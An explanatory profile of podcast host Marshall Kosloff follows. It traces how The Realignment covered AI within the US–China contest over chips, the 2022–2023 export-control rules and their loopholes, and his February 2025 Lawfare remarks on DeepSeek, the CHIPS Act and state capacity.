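# Marshall Kosloff on AI as US–China great-power competition

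## Marshall Kosloff, The Realignment and the US–China contest over chips

Marshall Kosloff is an American podcast host and think-tank fellow. In 2019 he and the journalist Saagar Enjeti started The Realignment, an interview show about US politics and policy. The show has often covered artificial intelligence through national security, particularly the rivalry between the United States and China over the chips that AI runs on. Kosloff studied political science at the University of Oregon and is neither an engineer nor a China scholar. He worked as a researcher on Firing Line with Margaret Hoover, a PBS interview programme, and most of his public work since then has been interviewing people.

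The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, launched the podcast and appointed both hosts as media fellows (Hudson Institute, *Hudson Announces Launch of New Podcast and Media Fellows*). Kosloff opened the first episode, on 6 August 2019, by saying the show would explore the consequences of Donald Trump's election, populist revolts in Europe and "the arrival of an aggressive and unapologetic China on the world stage" (transcript in Hudson Institute, *The Realignment Featuring J.D. Vance*, 2019).

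The show turned more toward technology policy a year later. In a July 2020 post for Lincoln Network (2020), Kosloff announced a collaboration with the group and wrote that the show would pay more attention to where Silicon Valley and Washington meet. Lincoln Network had begun in 2014 by hosting events for people from both. By February 2021 Kosloff was its director of outreach and media, and the Hewlett Foundation was funding the podcast with $330,000 over 24 months, according to Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* (2021). That title uses the name Lincoln Network adopted on 25 April 2023, as Foundation for American Innovation (2023) announced. Kosloff's ties to the group lasted at least until June 2024, when Hewlett gave it another $165,000 for the show over 12 months, as Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) records.

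Kosloff kept his Hudson fellowship alongside this and hosted a second weekly podcast there, Arsenal of Democracy. Its ninth episode is dated 18 October 2023 and its thirty-ninth 28 August 2024, according to My Podcast Data. By 11 February 2025 he was a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank, according to the Lawfare podcast episode *Chris Miller and Marshall Kosloff on the Abundance Agenda’s Implications* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025). He is now its director of special projects, according to Niskanen Center's *Marshall Kosloff*, and works on state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its decisions) and the abundance agenda, a movement to remove barriers to building housing, energy, infrastructure and technology. He also has posts at two University of Texas centres and at America's Frontier Fund, a technology investor, according to Strauss Center's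 *Marshall Kosloff*.

His undated biographies differ slightly. Niskanen's lists him as the current host of Arsenal of Democracy, while Hudson Institute's refers to both the fellowship and that podcast in the past tense. It is safer to rely on the dated pages.

Episodes of The Realignment are typically conversations of 45 minutes to an hour, very often with someone who has a new book out. Early guests included Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Marco Rubio. Enjeti is still billed as a host, but in the episodes that Metacast's *The Realignment* lists from October 2025 to June 2026, Kosloff does nearly all the interviewing and Enjeti appears as a returning guest.

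The audience is harder to establish. Hewlett described it as "policy and industry professionals", but a funder has reasons to describe it that way. Million Podcasts puts *The Realignment* at 161,800 listeners a month but gives no method, so the figure is best treated as a guess.

### Why AI became part of great-power competition

Great-power competition is long-term military, economic and technological rivalry between the strongest states, here mainly the United States and China. Kosloff doesn't seem attached to the term. On the Lawfare podcast he described Washington's approach to China as "Cold War 2, great power competition, pick your euphemism". A person can also use the phrase without adopting the competition framing, which means treating AI first as a contest between the two countries and judging policies by their effect on that contest.

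The official case for bringing AI into the rivalry is military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, improve autonomous weapons, model nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and watch its own citizens. China had also announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Bureau argued that the Chinese government, under its policy of military-civil fusion, works to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, so an American seller often can't tell where a chip will end up. If that is right, screening individual buyers won't do much, and controlling a whole class of chip starts to look reasonable.

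In Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, the economics writer Noah Smith put to Miller, a Tufts historian, the obvious objection that armies mostly run on old, cheap chips. Miller granted the premise and compared weapons to cars. Most of the thousand or so chips in a new car are simple ones that do things like move the windows, but the features that set one car apart from another need advanced chips, some of which are in data centres far from the car. Miller thinks tanks and missiles work in much the same way. He also said that slowing China's access to computing is one of the few ways Washington can affect Chinese military power over five to ten years.

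The 2022 rules also had a broader aim. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) reports that officials explained them by pointing to a speech that September in which Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave the goal as keeping "as large of a lead as possible". This goes further than denying China particular weapons, because a lead is a gap between two countries, and by that measure any Chinese advance in AI counts as a loss, whatever it is for.

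### From chip design to model

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised processors called AI chips. These are mostly GPUs, which were first built to draw graphics and are good at doing many simple calculations at once.

Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading GPUs, and Miller argues that its real advantage is CUDA, the programming interface that everyone in the industry already knows. TSMC, in Taiwan, does most of the manufacturing, and Miller told Lawfare's hosts that almost 99 percent of the GPUs used for AI come from the island. TSMC's new plant in Arizona is medium-sized by industry standards, and Miller says it could not come close to supplying the United States if the country lost access to Taiwan.

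TSMC in turn depends on toolmakers, above all the Dutch company ASML, which spent three decades developing the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The finished chips go into data centres, where operators link thousands of them and developers use them to train models.

A government can step in at almost any of these points, but some are much easier to police than others. Sales of ASML's advanced machines are about the easiest. The company makes only dozens a year, each takes several aircraft to move, and ASML's own staff have to be on site to keep it running, so Miller put the chance of China buying them through third countries at close to zero. Chips are much easier to smuggle because they are small and plentiful.

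Governments can also use industrial policy to build up their own part of the supply chain. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered grants and a tax credit to companies that build chip factories in the United States. Judging by Miller's numbers, that money can probably solve only part of the problem. About 70 percent of the cost of a cutting-edge factory is tools, which cost the same everywhere. Much of the American disadvantage lies in construction costs and permits, and Miller observed that a factory takes longer to build in the United States than in Europe. These obstacles connect the chip contest to Kosloff's other interest, which is whether American government can get things built.

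### How the chip rules work

Export controls are government rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the American list. Once it lists an item for a destination, sellers need a licence to ship it there, and the Bureau decides in advance how it will treat applications.

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-performance AI chips, and computers containing them, to its export controls on shipments to China. It would review most licence applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. The package took effect in stages, according to the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022): the limits on chipmaking tools on 7 October, those on Americans helping advanced Chinese chip factories on 12 October, and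 those on AI chips and supercomputers on 21 October.

The Bureau's rules covered any plant in China that made advanced logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. Chinese-owned plants faced the presumption of denial, and the Bureau would judge foreign-owned ones case by case.

US export controls would achieve little if they applied only to goods shipped from the United States, since the chips come from Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with American software or technology, which in practice include the leading AI chips. A company anywhere in the world then needs a US licence to sell them to a Chinese buyer, as Lawfare's *The US, China, and Semiconductors* explains.

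The control applied to an AI chip only if the chip met both parts of a test. The first part was arithmetic speed, measured by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. The limit was 4,800, which is the score of a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second (300 × 16). The second part was how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes a second. This part made some sense, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together.

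The rule was also easy to get around. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, exceeded the threshold for speed (312 × 16 = 4,992) and exactly met the one for data exchange. Nvidia produced a legal alternative for Chinese customers, the A800, which matched the A100's arithmetic speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Kosloff later said on Lawfare that the episode showed how hard such rules are to write, since chips built to fall under the limit turned out to be good enough for serious AI work.

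The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in the Federal Register on the 25th. As JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* notes, the rule dropped the data-exchange test, so a speed score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip, which brought the A800 under the controls. Officials explained, as quoted by Export Compliance Daily, that chips below the old threshold were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

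If the rule had limited only speed, a designer could also have split one forbidden chip into several smaller legal ones. Three chips that score 1,600 each add up to 4,800. To prevent this, the Bureau added a measure of "performance density", the speed score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. A chip that scores 1,600 or more now falls under the strictest control if its density is 5.92 or higher. At a score of 1,600, that means any chip smaller than about 270 square millimetres. A designer can still get under the limit by spreading the same circuits over more silicon, but that costs money.

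The Bureau also brought a second band of less dense chips under control, with a notification process for some sales. But it exempted some chips not meant for data centres, such as certain high-end gaming chips, according to Baker McKenzie. The Bureau also asked for public comments on companies that rent out computing power, whose customers can use chips without importing them.

In February 2025, Kosloff said the loophole had lasted one to two years and had been fixed recently. According to the official dates, it lasted a little over a year and was fixed about sixteen months before he spoke.

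Smith thought the most important objection to controls like these was that cutting China off pushes it to make everything itself. Miller replied that this gets the order of events wrong, since Chinese leaders had been calling for self-sufficiency since at least 2014 and were already spending billions of dollars a year on it. That seems a good answer on China's intentions, but it is weaker on effort, because a Chinese firm that can no longer buy Nvidia's best chips has a new reason to put up with worse domestic ones. Miller considered whether the controls might change how Chinese firms and their government work together, but was sceptical, mostly because nobody had explained how that would happen. He was also cautious about major new expansions of the controls, though he expected regular updates because Chinese buyers would keep setting up shell companies.

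### What can count as evidence of Kosloff's views

Most of the record consists of titles and descriptions for more than 600 episodes. These are good evidence of which topics the hosts thought worth an episode, and of the vocabulary around the show. For example, the title of a March 2024 interview about nuclear war included the words "Era of Great Power Competition". But they are poor evidence of what Kosloff believes, because most follow a formula in which he and the guest "discuss" the guest's thesis. On 2 April 2024 the show carried the case for forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, and two days later it carried the case against, according to the listing in Play Podcasts' *The Realignment*.

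Transcripts of his own show are better sources, but they mostly record his questions. In the first episode J.D. Vance, now vice president, said that Americans should think of China as they should have thought of Nazi Germany in the mid-1930s. Kosloff neither endorsed nor challenged the comparison, and a little later he asked Vance which supply chains he had in mind. It isn't clear from the transcript whether Kosloff agreed or just wanted to get to the next question.

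Kosloff's views are clearer when someone else interviews him. He discussed AI regulation on another interview podcast, Hidden Forces, in the episode *How to Think About This Political Moment*, but the published description lists only the topics, and his views are in the recording. His February 2025 conversation with Lawfare is more useful because it has a transcript and he answers direct questions about chips, China and AI. The transcript was generated by software, and Lawfare warns that it may contain errors. For example, it has "ship manufacturing" returning to the United States where Kosloff clearly said chips.

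Kosloff's own writing should be the best evidence of his views, since he chose every word. It includes "The Missing Liberal Story", an essay for the States Forum Journal that he adapted into an episode of The Realignment in February 2026, and a July 2020 Lincoln Network post announcing the show's turn towards technology policy. He mentioned neither China nor AI in that post.

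## What the episode record shows, 2022 to 2026

The Realignment covered chips before it covered AI. On 4 October 2022, three days before the US government announced its chip controls, the show released Kosloff's interview with Chris Miller about *Chip War* (no. 295). The description on Play Podcasts covers Taiwan's hold on chip manufacturing, the effects of a Chinese invasion and the prospects for making more chips in the United States. It doesn't mention AI, and neither do the other 49 entries from 20 July to 18 November 2022. On 7 October, the day of the announcement, Kosloff and Enjeti released an episode with "Semiconductors" in its title. Its description contains only links, so it's unclear whether they had seen the new rules when they recorded it.

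The podcast then took up AI as a story about the technology industry. "ChatGPT" first appears in the title of a subscriber question session on 11 January 2023. On 16 February the investors Aarthi Ramamurthy and Sriram Krishnan, who host The Good Time Show, joined both hosts to discuss ChatGPT, crypto, social media and press coverage of Silicon Valley (343).

The rivalry with China first came up on 21 March 2023, when Paul Scharre came on to discuss his book *Four Battlegrounds* (355). The episode's title, "The Global AI Race and the Future of Great Power Competition", stated the competition framing directly, but the description on Play Podcasts included Europe as a third contender.

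The next known AI episode of The Realignment, *Why Artificial Intelligence Won't Cause Mass Unemployment* (no. 370), was about jobs. Kosloff interviewed Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. The episode probably dates from between late April and October 2023, because its description links to Lincoln Network's announcement of its new name that April, and episode 420 came out on 26 October.

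On 2 November 2023 the guest was Gilman Louie, chief executive of America's Frontier Fund, where Kosloff now has a post (423). The fund invests in several technologies, including AI, and the conversation covered how the United States could out-innovate China. The Realignment's episode description ends with how society can balance "the promise and peril of emerging technologies". That is close to AI safety, but it could equally refer to energy or manufacturing.

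### The Reagan Forum interviews

In December 2023 the Foundation for American Innovation flew the show to the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual defence conference in California. Kosloff released five interviews from the trip:

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir (436, 7 December)
- Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and managing partner of the investment firm 8VC (437, 8 December)
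- Mike Slagh, chief executive of Shift and founder of the Defense Ventures Summit (438, 12 December)
- John Brennan, head of the public-sector business at Scale AI, and not the former CIA director of the same name (439, 14 December)
- Matthew George, chief executive of Merlin Labs, which works on autonomous flight (441, 19 December)

All five had a professional interest in defence technology. The series included no serving officials or critics of military AI. Slagh's episode was called "The Case for Building American Civil-Military Fusion", even though fourteen months earlier the Commerce Department had cited China's military-civil fusion as a reason for the chip controls.

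Only Brennan's description mentions AI. It covers AI's effect on warfare and how the United States can keep its strategic advantage. The interviews ran 23 to 40 minutes each, compared with a median of 58 minutes for the whole show, according to Play Podcasts.

On 21 December the show released an episode labelled "FAI Presents", in which Kosloff moderated a conversation between Jennifer Pahlka, the founder of Code for America, and Michael Kratsios, then a managing director at Scale AI. Kratsios was the second guest from Scale AI in eight days. On 22 December Heather Jo Richman of the U.S. Defense Investors Network discussed AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States (442). The episode description lists AI alongside quantum computing, undersea capabilities and hypersonics.

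The foundation paid to put Kosloff in a building full of defence executives, and he interviewed some of them. Nothing in the descriptions suggests that it picked the guests or saw the questions, though it may have shaped the coverage without doing either. But sponsorship can't fully explain these interviews, because Kosloff had interviewed Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, a year before the trip (320, 6 December 2022). He also interviewed Madeline Hart, co-founder of a Palantir publication, in March 2026, when he was already working at the Niskanen Center (598). The foundation probably paid for more of something he already wanted to do.

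The foundation's connection with the show also continued after its June 2024 grant. An interview with the former Texas official George P. Bush carried the "FAI Presents" label as late as 10 March 2025, according to Play Podcasts.

### From defence to abundance

The hosts returned to AI on 18 February 2024, when they asked whether OpenAI's video generator Sora would kill Hollywood. On 21 March, Admiral James Stavridis and Elliot Ackerman came back to discuss *2054*, their novel about AI, biotechnology and a changing world order (465). Their previous novel was about a war between the United States and China. The 26-minute episode is one of the few with both AI and China in the description.

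That description also links to the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm. On Play Podcasts, the same link appears in six other entries between 12 March and 2 May 2024, including one on falling birth rates, a subject far from technology investing. The link may have been an advertisement or an exchange of publicity, and there is no sign that it affected the choice of guests.

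Two episodes about China followed. Dmitri Alperovitch argued on 30 April that Taiwan would define the century (473), and David Sanger of the New York Times discussed his book *New Cold Wars* on 2 May (474). The description of Sanger's episode refers to the "technological aspects" of the contest, but neither description mentions AI or chips, so the episodes may have covered the rivalry without presenting AI as central to it.

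The show's main interest had changed by the autumn of 2024. The word "abundance" appears in none of the 50 entries from 9 December 2023 to 2 May 2024, but in 13 of the 50 from 6 October 2024 to 27 May 2025. AI appears in two of the later 50, neither of them about defence. Bush talked about AI's effect on elections, and the New Yorker writer John Cassidy discussed "the coming AI disruption" as part of a history of capitalism's critics (551, 15 May 2025).

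The show still covered China during those months. On 22 April 2025 Kosloff used the feed to introduce another podcast, Endless Frontiers, of which he was executive producer. His guest on the first episode was Rush Doshi, who directs the China Strategy Initiative at the Council on Foreign Relations. They discussed the competition framing itself, including how far the conversation about national competitiveness "can be reduced to our position relative to China".

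AI returned in two episodes in January 2026. On the 6th, George Dougherty discussed *Beast in the Machine*, his book on robotics and AI in warfare (588). The episode's description is more about small states and armed groups out-innovating the United States than about any great power, and it doesn't mention China. On the 22nd, Brink Lindsey, a senior vice president at Niskanen, discussed the crisis of liberal democracy, with the "challenges and opportunities" of AI last on the list of topics (590). On 28 May, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution explained how the United States might deter an invasion of Taiwan. Metacast truncates that episode's description, and the visible part doesn't mention AI or chips.

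### Counting the episodes

The listings contain 255 entries from six periods between July 2022 and June 2026. In the table below, an entry counts as an AI entry if its title or description contains "AI", "artificial intelligence" or the name of an AI product. Passing mentions count, including those in a guest's biography.

| Period | Entries | AI | AI in defence or geopolitics | AI and China together |
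|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Jul–18 Nov 2022 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 Nov 2022–4 Apr 2023 | 50 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 26 Oct–8 Dec 2023 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 Dec 2023–2 May 2024 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 Oct 2024–27 May 2025 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 Oct 2025–3 Jun 2026 | 30 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 255 | 13 | 6 | 3 |

AI comes up in about 5 percent of entries, and slightly under half of those are about defence or geopolitics. Only three entries mention both AI and China: the interviews with Scharre, Louie, and Stavridis and Ackerman, all between March 2023 and March 2024. That is far fewer than one would expect from a show known for treating AI as a contest with China. The show did use that framing, but it mostly covered other subjects, usually American party politics.

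The exact numbers depend on some judgement calls. Some entries in the listings are one-minute previews for subscribers rather than episodes, and the entry for 11 April 2024 is a notice that Kosloff was taking the day off. Between December 2023 and May 2024 there were 37 numbered episodes, and AI features in three, all of them about defence or geopolitics. George's interview on autonomous flight could reasonably count as a fourth. Counting Palantir's people as AI guests would raise the total further, though the descriptions of their episodes are about defence procurement and industry. None of these choices would make AI a main subject of the show.

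For the last row, full descriptions exist for only 18 of the 30 entries. Both AI mentions are among those 18, and Lindsey's comes at the end of a long description, the part that Metacast cuts off. The true number of AI mentions for the period could therefore be higher than two.

AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), human extinction and export controls don't appear in any of the 255 titles and descriptions. Guests or hosts may still have raised them on the show. Kosloff can talk about export controls in some detail, as he did on Lawfare, and an interview about Taiwan or chips could easily cover them without the description mentioning it. The same caution applies to alignment and extinction.

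The record also has large gaps. The six stretches leave out nos. 358 to 419, 475 to 510 and 555 to 577, a total of 121 numbered episodes, as well as everything after 3 June 2026. Lee's interview is the only known AI episode from these gaps.

The first gap includes May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. The third gap includes September 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Those were two of the most likely times for a general politics show to discuss extinction risk, so the topic's absence from the 255 entries doesn't show that it was absent from the whole run.

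### Books, employers and a second podcast

The timing of book releases probably explains more of the guest list than any sponsor does. Miller, Scharre, Stavridis and Ackerman, Alperovitch, Sanger, Dougherty and Freymann all came on to discuss subjects they had written books about. If guests are chosen this way, a topic gets an episode when someone has written a suitable book about it, and national security writers produce such books steadily.

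The episodes' shift from defence executives to Niskanen Center scholars also roughly follows Kosloff's own move between institutions. Steve Teles, a senior fellow at Niskanen, is in six of the 50 entries from October 2024 to May 2025, and Lindsey, who supplied one of the two AI mentions in 2026, is a colleague there. It's hard to say which change caused the other, because people also change jobs when their interests change.

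The show has booked guests who dispute the premises of American military competition. Van Jackson argued in January 2023 that the United States often threatens peace in Asia (335). William Hartung and Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, which favours military restraint, debated the trillion-dollar Pentagon budget with Kosloff in November 2025 (583). But the available descriptions of those episodes don't mention AI, so the show seems to have covered AI separately from dissent about American power.

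The Realignment is also only part of Kosloff's output. Arsenal of Democracy was also running when the Reagan interviews came out, and the two shows shared at least one guest. Adam Hammer, who runs a company that builds technology start-ups in New Mexico, discussed on The Realignment how to fund the technology America needs "to Win the 21st Century" (433, 30 November 2023). He also appeared in Hudson Institute's *An Innovative Arsenal of Democracy Benefits More than Just Defense*, about the commercial benefits of defence research. Some of Kosloff's conversations about military technology will have gone to Arsenal of Democracy instead, and the table leaves them out.

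## What Kosloff argues in his own words

Kosloff set out his views on chips, AI and China most fully on the Lawfare podcast of 11 February 2025. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, two Lawfare editors who teach law, interviewed him alongside Chris Miller. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an AI model that reasons through a problem before answering, and alarmed investors had sold off Nvidia's shares. Much of the conversation was about whether American policy had failed.

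Kosloff left the technical questions to Miller and described himself as someone who "covers politics and policy". Most of his claims are about what people in Washington believe and how those beliefs mislead them.

### Chips, oil and Taiwan

Frazier asked whether it made sense to call chips the new oil. Kosloff replied that everyone had said the same of data in the 2010s, which he thought was mostly hype. He found the comparison more accurate for chips because they are central to both domestic and foreign policy. Cars, computers and armed forces all need them.

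This shows that chips matter, but not that they behave like oil. A government can store oil for decades. Miller said later in the conversation that companies write off data-centre chips over about five years, after which they are more or less worthless. A stockpile of AI chips would lose its value quickly, so a country that fears losing its supply needs access to working factories.

Kosloff wanted enough domestic chip factories to get through a Taiwan crisis or a similar disruption. He thought people had become confused about this objective over the previous two years. In his view, the aim was not to bring all chipmaking back and return to the 1960s or 70s.

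Kosloff didn't say how much would be enough. Miller said the United States was "horrifically unprepared" for such a crisis and called TSMC's Arizona plant the first of many steps. According to the description of a later conversation, *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, the CHIPS Act's $39 billion was "never meant to de-risk the U.S. from China or Taiwan", and self-sufficiency is neither affordable nor desirable. If so, Kosloff was right about what the policy was not meant to do, but expected too much of it in a crisis.

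The same description suggests measuring economic security by "time to recovery". Kosloff's goal looks more realistic by that standard, because even a medium-sized plant gives a country trained staff and working production lines to expand from. But the United States would still be short of chips in the meantime.

Rozenshtein asked why Taiwan's government would let TSMC build in America at all, since the United States might be less willing to defend the island if it depended less on Taiwan. Miller agreed that many Taiwanese see it that way, and said TSMC wouldn't have gone to Arizona without a fair amount of American pressure.

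The main domestic alternative is Intel, which Miller said was still the largest maker of advanced chips in the United States. He blamed its decline on years of underinvestment under pressure for quarterly earnings, and compared it with Boeing and General Electric. Intel was losing staff and customers, and he wasn't sure anyone could turn it around, so Washington subsidised foreign companies as well. Kosloff's "enough" therefore depended on Intel and some reluctant foreign companies.

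### DeepSeek and the American lead

According to Kosloff, people in venture capital and Washington policy circles already accepted that China had a much larger navy and was better at manufacturing critical technologies. They consoled themselves with AI, which "was supposed to be the one thing we had". They credited America's lead in AI to its big technology companies and capital. R1 seemed to match American models for far less money, which cast doubt on both the lead and that explanation.

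Other accounts from the time support his account of what people believed. A Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode presented DeepSeek as a challenge to "the conventional wisdom that the United States leads the AI race". The notes to *DeepSeek Deep Dive*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, refer to a "massive reaction" by policymakers and the stock market.

Rozenshtein wasn't sure the reaction made sense. China has more than a billion people and puts great effort into science and engineering, so he asked whether anyone had really expected to outsmart it forever. He also asked why it would be such a dramatic change if the American lead had shrunk from two years to twelve months, or nine. If this was America's "Sputnik moment", he said, Americans had been "criminally underrating" Chinese technical ability.

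Kosloff thought the Sputnik comparison was a good one because Sputnik's effect had been political. The Soviet satellite of 1957 mattered because of the story Americans told about it, not because it gave Moscow an immediate missile advantage. He expected the story about R1 to shape several years of policy.

This is a reasonable account of Washington, but it doesn't answer Rozenshtein's question, which was whether a shorter lead matters strategically. Kosloff replied that people would act as if it did. He also seems to have thought the alarm was partly justified, because he had said earlier that Americans "should be freaking out". Sputnik was also real evidence of what Soviet rockets could do, because the Soviets launched it on a version of their first intercontinental missile. R1 was likewise some evidence of what Chinese engineers could do, even if the panic was out of proportion.

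Kosloff went too far when he said no one had expected America to lose its advantage, because some people in Washington were already worried and already using the Sputnik metaphor. In July 2023 Michael Brown (2023), a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, gave written testimony to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. One section was headed "The Sputnik Moment Has Long Since Passed". Brown was writing about technology in general, and called American measures so far "piecemeal and slow".

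Miller objected that AI specialists had known about DeepSeek for months. He had searched his email and found more than a hundred conversations about the company, going back to mid-2024. By the best estimates, DeepSeek had tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, and he said the popular story that it had trained its model with a tiny amount of compute was "just not true". He also cited the chief executive of Anthropic, an American AI company, as saying DeepSeek had roughly repeated what Anthropic did for its previous model.

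Kosloff didn't dispute any of this. He later used Miller's inbox as an example of evidence Washington had missed. Miller's account doesn't refute Kosloff's claim about politics, since policymakers who ignore specialists are easy to shock. But it makes R1 much weaker evidence that the technical lead had disappeared.

Later estimates also suggest that the US lead survived. When the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, a speaker on ChinaTalk's *Trump to Sell H200s to China* put the leading Chinese models "at most 12 months behind", close to Rozenshtein's hypothetical figure from ten months earlier. Kosloff had talked about the lead "just going away", though he also said it was too early to know what R1 would mean in the long run.

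### Was DeepSeek unusually cheap?

Miller thought R1's low price was normal too. He said AI costs had fallen tenfold roughly every six months since late 2023, in a price war that the French company Mistral had probably started, and that DeepSeek's prices fitted this trend exactly.

Miller gave no source or method for his rate of a tenfold fall in costs every six months, which is a hundredfold fall every year. At that rate, costs would have fallen about 300-fold over the fifteen months or so before the Lawfare conversation. If a tenfold fall took a year instead, they would have fallen only about 18-fold.

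His main point holds at either rate, since even at the slower one everyone should have expected much cheaper models by early 2025. It's less clear that DeepSeek was exactly on trend, because he didn't give a price for R1 or name a comparable model. If the trend was slower than he thought, a given price cut is also more unusual.

Rozenshtein was also puzzled that cheaper AI had hurt Nvidia. He brought up the Jevons paradox, the idea that when something gets cheaper, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total. Miller agreed, and said Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent but regained about half of that the next day. He added that models like R1 need more compute per answer, because they do better when they run longer. If that's right, R1 strengthened Kosloff's first point, since cheap models would make countries more dependent on chips.

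### Passing a law and getting something built

Kosloff's main complaint about Washington was that it treats announcements as achievements. When a start-up raises $100 million, he said, nobody in Silicon Valley thinks it has succeeded, because it still has to do well enough to raise more money later without its value falling. He said Washington had passed the CHIPS Act and huge clean-energy subsidies and behaved as though the work was done. He wanted officials to ask how many electric-car charging stations had gone up and how long they took to build.

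This is the question of state capacity. Kosloff's example from the 2010s was whether the government could launch a working website for Obamacare after Congress had passed the law. He sees the abundance agenda as a separate movement that needs the state capacity movement. Abundance supporters identify what America is short of, including housing, energy, data centres and compute, but someone still has to ask whether the government can do anything about those shortages.

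Kosloff's complaint seems to be about American government in general, and he also applies it to chips. It doesn't depend on the competition with China. He also appeared on the Tech Policy Podcast, and the topics listed for TechFreedom's *The Abundance Agenda* include energy, defence procurement and state capacity, but not AI or China.

Kosloff was less convincing on why chip factories were late. He described the CHIPS Act as partly a political project through which the Biden administration hoped to show that government could steer industry after decades of leaving it to the market. It came with expectations about union labour and on-site childcare, which Kosloff used to illustrate his view that American liberals try to do too many things at once. He may be right about liberals, but the example is weak support because, as he admitted, accounts conflict on whether these expectations caused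 delays.

Kosloff discussed Stargate just after OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX had announced the plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. By comparison, Miller said, Microsoft was spending $80 billion that year and Meta $65 billion. Kosloff warned against taking the headline figure at face value, since only about $100 billion was ready and the backers had to raise the rest. Yet he also thought the arrival of outside investors was what mattered about the project. That is a fair point about where the industry was heading, but he had said that money raised shouldn't count as success.

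### Metaphors and national security

Rozenshtein worried about how long all this investment would last. A highway is useful for decades. The companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s overestimated demand and many went bankrupt, but the fibre was still there when customers came. The chips in a data centre last only five years, so they may no longer be useful if demand arrives late.

Kosloff treated this as a problem of political language. People who pitch data centres to Washington as infrastructure in the national interest invite a comparison with roads, but unlike roads, data centres have to make a profit and their equipment ages quickly. He thought officials "outsource the narrative and metaphorical thinking" and should instead work out for themselves where each comparison fails.

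Kosloff thought this was harder now that AI had become a national security subject. When fibre companies failed, it was mostly a matter for the private sector. He said people in the 1990s probably did tie fibre to national competition, but without thinking the country's survival depended on it. He saw "a lot of warning signs" in the change but didn't say what they were. One plausible danger is that companies with bad investments could ask for public money by arguing that their failure would help China.

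By this point Kosloff had himself defended two borrowed comparisons, one to Sputnik and one to oil. He carefully limited the Sputnik comparison to politics. Like the highway comparison, the oil comparison is weak because it hides how quickly chips lose their value.

Kosloff didn't use the most common metaphor, a race, though Frazier and Rozenshtein both did. He talked about leadership and a lead. He may also want something other than victory. In 2023 he published a newsletter essay on China policy, listed on Reletter, titled "Preserve, Deter, & Accommodate". Accommodating China seems inconsistent with racing against it, but he didn't bring up accommodation on Lawfare.

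### The export controls and his forecast

Kosloff thought DeepSeek had exposed two weaknesses in the chip controls. The first was smuggling. He said there was a market that got good chips into China, though he wasn't accusing Nvidia or any particular Chinese company. The second was the loophole for chips built to fall just under the 2022 limits, which he thought had helped DeepSeek get as far as it had.

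Neither the loopholes nor the smuggling led Kosloff to give up on the controls. The loopholes "have been closed", he said, and smuggling was a matter for law enforcement. When Frazier asked whether Washington would now abandon the controls or commit to them more strongly, Kosloff said he expected it to keep them but stop treating them as the answer to everything. He thought critics on the right and in the centre mostly objected that people had declared the controls a success too early.

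Miller also expected more attention to enforcement. He said the Biden administration had enforced controls badly, partly because it lacked focus and partly because it didn't want to push other countries to help. Frazier added that funding for enforcement was tiny compared with the market, and credited Kosloff with the broader point that the government announces controls and then forgets to carry them out. By that standard, Kosloff was too relaxed about smuggling, because a control does little if the government can't enforce it.

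Kosloff was also wrong that the loopholes were closed. The same month, Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the software company AE Studio, gave a similar account of the chip loophole on City Journal's podcast. But he said Chinese companies could still use computing power in places like Singapore, and he thought they were doing so. He expected measures from Biden's last days in office to fix this.

The most ambitious of those measures was the diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers and limited how many AI chips most of them could buy. When Frazier asked about it by name, Kosloff seemed to agree that the Trump administration would build on it, but he discussed only the older controls. The administration announced in May 2025 that it was scrapping the rule, days before companies had to start complying.

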